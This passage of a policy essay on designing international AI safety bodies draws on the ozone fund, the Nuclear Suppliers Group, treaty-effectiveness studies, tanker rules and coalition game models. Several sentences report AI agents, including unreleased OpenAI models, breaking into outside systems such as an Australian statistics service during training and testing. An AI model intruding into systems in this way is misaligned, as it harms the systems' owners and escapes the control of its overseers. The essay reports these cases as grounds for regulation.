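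Some of the restrictions used against CFCs would work better for AI than others. Governments could restrict advanced chips, as they did CFCs, and stop foreign companies from selling AI services in their markets. But the ban on AI-made goods that Trager and colleagues proposed would face the same problem as the abandoned ban on electronics cleaned with CFCs.

Besides applying trade pressure, the parties offered developing countries extra time and money. Those with low consumption got ten more years to meet the limits, but China and India still objected that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should pay for substitutes. In 1990 the parties created a fund to cover the agreed extra costs of compliance. It had $160 million for its first three years, with up to $80 million more if large countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich and developing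 countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's committee, and neither group can outvote the other.

An AI fund could pay for secure data centres, trained evaluators or access to certified models, on condition that recipients reported incidents and enforced common standards. The Shanghai organisation promises help without safety conditions. The leaders who signed the September appeal want common standards but have not created a fund. A fund would give poorer countries, including those that have already signed in Shanghai, a practical reason to join. Money would do much less to attract the United States, and it may also do less to attract China, which was far poorer when it joined the ozone treaty.

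### How nuclear suppliers limited their customers

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied research reactor, which used American heavy water. The following year, seven supplier countries began meeting in London. They included the United States and the Soviet Union, as well as France, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1978 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had grown to 15 members, published common conditions for nuclear exports. Buyers had to accept safeguards, protect the material from theft and promise not to use what they bought for nuclear explosives.

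The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no treaty and cannot punish its members. Its 48 members decide by consensus and apply the group's guidelines through their own export laws. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, the members added controls on goods with both civilian and nuclear uses. They also agreed to supply major nuclear items to non-nuclear-weapon states only if those states accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material.

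Suppliers can also make exceptions for countries they favor. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to let members sell civilian nuclear technology to India, although India had nuclear weapons and did not accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. China has supplied further reactors to Pakistan, arguing that an agreement made before it joined the group in 2004 allowed the sales. Many countries without nuclear industries have long seen the group as a cartel that preserves its members' advantage.

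Chip suppliers could form a similar group. The most advanced chips depend on American designs, Dutch lithography machines, Japanese materials, South Korean memory and Taiwanese factories, so a few governments could require buyers to register large clusters and allow inspections. This could begin without a treaty. But the nuclear suppliers agreed mainly on limiting other countries, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept building weapons. A chip group led by Washington would likewise put conditions on customers while leaving most American frontier development unrestricted. China would have good reason to make its own chips faster rather than accept them.

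### If neither the United States nor China joins

Suppose the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Kenya form an AI safety organisation, and neither leading power joins. The six designs would fare very differently:

| Design | What it could still do | Leverage | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scientific assessment** | Nearly everything, with American and Chinese scientists serving as individuals | Credibility and published evidence | Data that companies keep secret |
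| **Institute network** | Test released and open-weight models | Technical skill and public warnings | Early access to new models |
| **Information-sharing** | Warn members about attacks and weaknesses | Reporting duties on companies that sell to members | Incidents that only a foreign developer knows about |
| **Standards with audit** | Set conditions for selling AI to members | Access to a large, rich market | Models that developers use only internally |
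| **Inspection** | Check data centres on members' territory | National law and chip supply | About 90% of known computing power |
| **Joint laboratory** | Study safety, mostly on smaller or open-weight models | Public money and researchers | The newest models |

Scientific assessment would lose the least, because it depends on evidence, not control over developers. Information-sharing would also be useful from the first day. If an agent broke into a Japanese ministry, Japan could warn the other members within hours, even if the developer stayed silent. However, a crisis channel between Washington and Beijing is the one form of sharing that no outside group can provide.

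Market access would give the group its strongest influence over American and Chinese companies. Suppose a developer earns 25% of its revenue in member countries, and meeting their testing standard would cost 3% of its total revenue. Complying makes financial sense if the developer thinks refusing would carry more than a 12% chance of losing those markets. After testing, it may release the same safer model everywhere, since separate versions cost money. The legal scholar Anu Bradford describes this pattern in *The Brussels Effect* (2020), showing how companies apply some European rules to their products worldwide.

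But a rule that applies only when a company sells a model would have applied too late to prevent several of the 2026 failures. The agent that entered Australia's health statistics service was an experimental model that OpenAI had not released. To prevent such cases, members would have to make the sale of any model conditional on how the company trains and tests all its models. Washington would probably object to that as foreign control over American laboratories. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American technology companies.

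Control over chip supply gives the group more leverage, but using it is much more dangerous. American chip designers depend on factories that use Dutch machines, and South Korean companies make most of the high-speed memory in AI chips. If the Netherlands and South Korea cut off supplies, they could slow frontier development everywhere. They would also damage their own companies and their alliances with the United States, whose export laws cover many of the parts in the Dutch machines. It would be much easier for the group to use this leverage to ask for something small, such as a record of where new chips go, than to demand inspections in Texas.

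The coalition could therefore learn a great deal, warn its members and improve the models they buy, but it could not stop a dangerous training run in either leading country. Inspection depends on both countries' membership more than any other design does.

### One central body or many

Governments could put all of these functions into one organisation or divide them among several. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, compares the two options using the history of other international regimes. A central body can have more political weight, and it saves governments the cost of attending many overlapping meetings. It can also be slow and hard to reform, and it may be too weak if its founders lower their demands to attract everyone.

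Cihon, Maas and Kemp thought a well-designed central body could work well for a coherent set of issues, but they warned that governments might get stuck with an inadequate one, which could be worse than having several bodies. This risk is serious for AI because an organisation designed around large training runs might lose its purpose if developers found a cheaper way to build the same models.

In their Carnegie Endowment paper, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick expect several overlapping bodies instead of one. They see an advantage in this because governments can choose different members for different tasks. Every country can help assess the science, while a smaller group with the right skills tests dangerous models. They also want companies and civil society groups to be full members of some bodies, which would be difficult in a traditional treaty organisation.

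They acknowledge two drawbacks. With nobody in charge, institutions can duplicate some work and leave other work undone. Governments that dislike one body can also turn to another, which is called forum shopping, or found a rival. Klein and Patrick describe cyberspace as a warning of how far disagreement between major powers can divide governance. In 2018, for example, the UN General Assembly created two separate groups on how states should behave online. The United States had proposed a group of 25 members, and Russia had proposed one open to every country. Their work overlapped for over a year, though both produced consensus reports in 2021.

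AI already has similar overlaps. Kenya belongs to the network of safety institutes, signed the Shanghai agreement and supported the September appeal. A small institute that sends staff to all three has fewer people left to test models. Worse, if the Shanghai organisation and a Western-led body ran separate reporting systems, a report of an attack that began in Brazil might reach only one of them before the attack spread to Canada.

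Klein and Patrick suggest that governments reduce these costs by agreeing on principles at the outset and keeping participation wide on some issues. They praised Britain for inviting China to the Bletchley summit. Much of this work would not require a single authority. Rival bodies could keep their own members but share a definition of a serious incident and a reporting form, and automatically exchange urgent alerts. Kenya could then warn both groups of an attack with one report.

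## Which agreements have worked

An AI agreement with the right members can still fail, either because they break it or because it requires nothing new of them. Researchers therefore separate two questions:

- Compliance is whether states do what the text says.
- Effectiveness is whether the text changes what they do, in the direction its drafters intended.

The United States and the Soviet Union complied with their first agreement to limit offensive nuclear missiles, made in 1972, but it had little effect. It froze the number of land-based launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) points out that both countries could obey it while adding missiles on submarines.

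Some members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), broke its rules. European governments subsidised oilseed growers, Japan restricted beef imports and the United States limited sugar imports. Even so, *Does the WTO Promote Trade?* combines 2,547 estimates from 71 papers on the two institutions and finds that they increased trade on average, though the estimates vary widely.

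The same could happen with AI. If developers already tested each new model for two weeks, a rule requiring two weeks would have perfect compliance and no effect. If the rule required eight weeks and developers managed only six, they would all be in breach but would be testing three times as long as before.

### What the statistics show

The broadest evidence comes from Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the impact of a treaty. They then combined the results of 82 studies, which gave 199 estimates for 53 treaties. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects:

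| Field | Treaties | With enforcement | Measurable benefit overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trade and finance** | 20 | 9 | Yes |
| **Environment** | 5 | 2 | No |
| **Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security** | 28 | 0 | No |

The researchers also compared four features of treaties outside trade and finance: information sharing, monitoring, hearing complaints and enforcement (such as financial sanctions or expulsion). Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* reports that only enforcement was associated with better results. This is discouraging for AI, where governments have mostly agreed to share information and compare tests. But the finding depends on just two treaties, because only two of the 33 outside trade and finance had any enforcement, according to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*.

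The method also does not show how large or valuable an effect is. To compare outcomes as different as torture and air pollution, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures only how clearly the effect differs from zero. Governments may also add monitoring mainly to agreements they expect others to break, which would make monitoring look useless even if it helped.

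Treaties negotiated among fewer countries also tended to do better. Effects were larger when researchers measured them from signing rather than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that governments influence each other during negotiations. If so, soft law may bring some of the same benefit sooner.

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an association with more child labour. That does not prove it harmed children, because almost every country has joined it and researchers have few non-members to compare with members. Repressive governments may also have signed for diplomatic credit without intending to change anything.

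### Organisations that stop working

A treaty organisation can also outlive its usefulness. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 international organisations that promoted free trade among their members between 1948 and 2013. Each organisation received a rating for every year of its existence:

- It was alive if it met at least once that year and its members traded at least as much as their size, distance and other basic features would predict.
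- It was a "zombie" if it kept operating but its members traded less than predicted.
- It was dead if the standard yearbook of international organisations did not list it or listed it as inactive.

About 52% of the organisations were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade body, held no full meeting for 18 years after 1994 because of conflicts among its members, but it did not formally close. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) reports that, across all fields, more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 have died.

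Gray found that organisations were more likely to remain active if their staff had real authority and worked in a city where skilled people wanted to live. The Caribbean Community, based in Guyana, had trouble filling senior posts as crime rose and the country fell behind its neighbours. An AI body would face even stronger competition for staff, because the people who can test frontier models can also work for the companies that build them.

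These figures cover only trade bodies, and low trade is an imperfect sign of failure. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little for trade but became an effective peacekeeping organisation. Gray (2026) points out in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* that a dormant body can also preserve legal authority and contacts that governments may need later. The World AI Cooperation Organization could therefore become useful for safety even if it achieves little in its first years, but frequent meetings would not be evidence that it had become useful.

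### Two rules for the same oil tankers

The political scientist Ronald Mitchell found an unusually clear test of why some rules work. After delivering their oil, tankers used to fill the empty cargo tanks with seawater to keep the ship stable. The water mixed with leftover oil, and crews pumped the mixture into the sea before they took on the next cargo. Governments tried two ways of stopping this:

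1. From 1954, they limited how much oil a tanker could discharge. Many crews ignored the limits. Until 1978, discharges ran from three to more than thirty times the legal amount, in the figures that Downs and colleagues take from Mitchell's work.
2. In 1978, they agreed to require separate tanks that carried only seawater. These tanks left less room for cargo and were expensive to install, but compliance was almost perfect.

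Mitchell (1994) stresses in *Regime design matters* that both rules applied to the same countries over the same period, and that owners had strong financial reasons to break both. Differences between law-abiding and lawless countries therefore cannot explain the result.

The discharge limits were very hard to enforce. A crew could pump out oil at night, far from land, and by the time anyone found the slick, it was difficult to prove which ship had left it. The government whose flag the ship flew then had to prosecute, and fines were usually low.

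Tanks are much easier to check. An inspector in any port could see whether a tanker had the right equipment and a valid certificate, and the port's government could detain the ship without waiting for the flag state. One day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine. Owners also needed shipyards, insurers and the private societies that certify ships, and few of these would risk their business on an illegal tanker. In a companion article, Mitchell (1994) describes a system that forced compliance by preventing most violations instead of punishing them afterwards.

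Power also mattered. *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell 1993) explains that Britain led the early efforts to control oil pollution, but by the 1970s the United States, which cared more about the problem and had far more influence, had taken the lead. American pressure helps explain why governments adopted the equipment rule, but not why owners obeyed it so much better than the discharge limits, which stayed in force.

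Equipment solves the problem only if it works without the crew's cooperation. Separate tanks meet that condition because the seawater never touches the cargo. Ships also have to filter oily water from their engine rooms, but crews can bypass the filters with a hidden pipe. In 2016 Princess Cruise Lines agreed to pay $40 million after one of its crews did this.

### Why governments break agreements

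Researchers disagree about how much punishment agreements need. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that governments seldom break treaties deliberately. They enter only agreements that suit their interests, their officials are used to following rules, and recalculating the costs and benefits of every obligation would take too much time. When a state does fall short, Chayes and Chayes see three common reasons:

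- The text is unclear, so governments can honestly disagree about what it requires.
- The state lacks the money, skills or control over its companies to do what it promised.
- Social and economic changes take time, so a state may be behind at one moment and still be on course.

Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the controlled chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the data without help, so punishing them would have achieved little. To improve compliance, scholars in what others call the managerial school recommend clearer rules, technical and financial help, more openness and better ways to settle disputes.

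Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally high, but argue that this is because most treaties require little more than governments would have done anyway. They compare treaties to school orchestras that rehearse less but still make few mistakes because they have switched to easier music. The important measure for them is an agreement's depth, meaning how far it moves states from what they would otherwise have done, because states have more to gain by cheating on deeper agreements.

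In an illustrative model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. If one breaks an agreement to cut tariffs, the other raises its own for a time. With the numbers chosen for the model, two periods of retaliation were enough to sustain a 5% cut. Deeper cuts needed longer retaliation, and even a threat to retaliate forever could not sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

History offers some support for the argument by Downs and colleagues that deeper cooperation requires stronger enforcement. Under the 1922 Washington naval treaty, Japan and Italy deliberately built the cruisers *Atago* and *Gorizia* 20% larger than announced. When trade rules became stricter in the 1990s, governments also made it easier to punish violations. But the American and Soviet missile treaties of 1987 and 1991 made deep cuts without formal penalties, although Soviet politics was changing so much that some cuts might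 have happened anyway. Downs and colleagues also concede that new technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined.

Some cases could be credited to either patient diplomacy or pressure. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a radar near Krasnoyarsk, hundreds of kilometres from where its missile defence treaty with the United States allowed. The United States stayed in the treaty, kept raising the matter, and made progress on other arms agreements depend on resolving it. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

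The two accounts describe different kinds of failure, and both are likely in agreements on AI. Kenya might fail to test a model because it had too few specialists, and money and training would help. The United States and China have the specialists, so more training would not stop either from skipping a test to get ahead.

### Agreements that enforce themselves

No world government can punish a state for leaving a treaty, so Scott Barrett asked in 1994 which agreements could hold together without that threat. He called an agreement self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

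Suppose ten identical countries each decide whether to make their developers test new models thoroughly. A country that requires testing loses 5 points, but the testing makes AI safer everywhere, which is worth 2 points to each of the ten countries, including the one that tests. A country that tests alone has a net loss of 3 points, so none will. If all ten test, each gains 20 − 5 = 15 points.

Yet only three countries would stay in an agreement:

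- With three members, each gets 6 − 5 = 1. If one left, the other two would lose a point each by continuing, so they would stop testing as well. The country that left would get 0, so it is better off staying.
- With four members, each gets 8 − 5 = 3. If one left, the other three would still gain by testing, and the country that left would get 6 for nothing.

The seven outsiders get 6 points each and the three members get 1 each, a total of 45 out of a possible 150. More countries join when there is less to gain. If a country's testing gave each of the ten only 0.6 points, nine would join, but even full cooperation would yield only 10 points in total. A long list of signatories can therefore be a sign that an agreement achieves little.

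Trade restrictions can change the result, as Barrett later argued they did for the Montreal Protocol. Suppose that each member refuses to buy AI products from outsiders, and that each refusal costs an outsider 1 point:

| Countries already in | Outsider's score if it joins | If it stays out, without restrictions | If it stays out, with restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| **4** | 5 | 8 | 4 |
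| **6** | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| **9** | 15 | 18 | 9 |

Without restrictions, every outsider does better by staying out, but with them, joining becomes better once four countries are in, and the advantage grows with each new member. A treaty could therefore take effect only once it had enough members to pass that point. The example leaves out what the restrictions cost the members, which is one reason to doubt such a threat against the United States.

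### The trouble with famous cases

States choose which agreements to join, so members and outsiders differ before a treaty has done anything. This causes selection bias, in which a treaty gets credit for differences that already existed. Suppose 40 countries sign an AI testing treaty and 60 refuse, and 36 of the signatories (90%) test their models while only 6 of the others (10%) do. If 35 of those 36 were already testing before they signed, at most one country started testing because of the treaty, even though the gap between the two groups makes it look very effective.

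Researchers have disagreed about whether an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for trade changed countries' behavior. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that accepted the rule were less likely to impose restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the countries most likely to comply were also the most likely to accept the rule. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) answered that a treaty can both attract willing states and constrain them later, and that selection explained little of the gap between the two sets of results.

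Case studies have their own selection problem, because people remember the successes. There are more than 250,000 treaties, but proposals for AI keep citing the same few, such as those on nuclear energy, aviation and ozone. If all the famous successes had small secretariats, that would suggest small secretariats help only if the forgotten failures tended to have larger ones.

Experts disagree about which famous agreements succeeded. Many consider the plan to clean up the Mediterranean a triumph of scientific cooperation, while Downs and colleagues call it an embarrassing failure with no meaningful limits on dumping. They are also unimpressed by the Montreal Protocol, because most of the early cuts came before governments had ratified it. That criticism fits the protocol's modest 1987 limits better than the much stricter ones that followed. Mitchell's study avoids many of these problems by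 comparing two rules in the same countries, but it covers only one industry.

### Conditions for an AI rule

The evidence is too thin for a formula, but it supports six conditions to check before governments adopt a rule:

1. The rule requires more than governments and companies would do without it.
2. Outsiders can detect a violation without relying on the violator's own account, which inspectors in Iraq could not do.
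3. Someone other than the violator's own government can withhold something valuable, and can afford to do so. Grey-listing shows that the fear of a loss may be enough, even where evidence of the loss is mixed.
4. Those who have to comply know what to do and have the means to do it.
5. Enough important countries take part that joining is worth more than staying out.
6. The body in charge has skilled staff and enough independence to use them.

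A duty to test frontier models before release would meet some of these conditions, depending on how governments worded it. A rule that told developers to test every new model thoroughly would, like the discharge limits, govern conduct that outsiders rarely see, and "thoroughly" could mean almost anything. Governments could instead forbid cloud companies and app stores from offering a frontier model unless an approved outside tester had certified that exact version. Anyone could then check whether a model on sale had a certificate, much as a port inspector checks a tanker.

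The second version would also remove much of the reward for cheating, which is the advantage of detaining a ship over fining its owner. Suppose a developer with revenue of $2 billion a year has a new model that would bring in another $1 billion a year, and testing takes a month. Skipping the test would earn it about $83 million in extra sales. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $60 million, so the developer might break the rule and pay. If no cloud company would carry the model without a certificate, the developer would earn little by finishing early.

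However, American and Chinese companies run most of the data centres that would have to refuse uncertified models, and their governments would have to enforce this. The EU could impose the rule on companies serving its market, which would meet the third condition there but not in the United States or China. The rule would also need to cover developers' own services, because a company with its own data centres could supply customers directly. Even then, a developer could publish an open-weight model on any website.

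Testing capacity is a smaller obstacle, since most countries could accept certificates from a few trusted testers. But a pass from one country would have to mean the same as a pass from another, and the AI safety institutes have not yet achieved this.

The certificate is the weakest part of the comparison with tankers. A separate ballast tank keeps oil out of the seawater on every voyage, whereas a model that passes a test may behave differently in use, so a certificate proves only that someone ran the tests. Several leading developers already let government institutes test models before release, so a rule that only required outside testing could be widely followed and change almost nothing. To meet the first condition, the rule would have to specify which test results block a release.

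The rule would also have to apply well before a model is sold, since OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems during training and testing. Governments could require a first test before a developer gives a new model access to the internet. That would address the more urgent danger, but outsiders cannot easily see what happens inside a company's computers. For this part of the rule, governments would depend on inspectors, whistleblowers or the developer's own records, as they once depended on tanker crews to report how much oil they had pumped into the sea.
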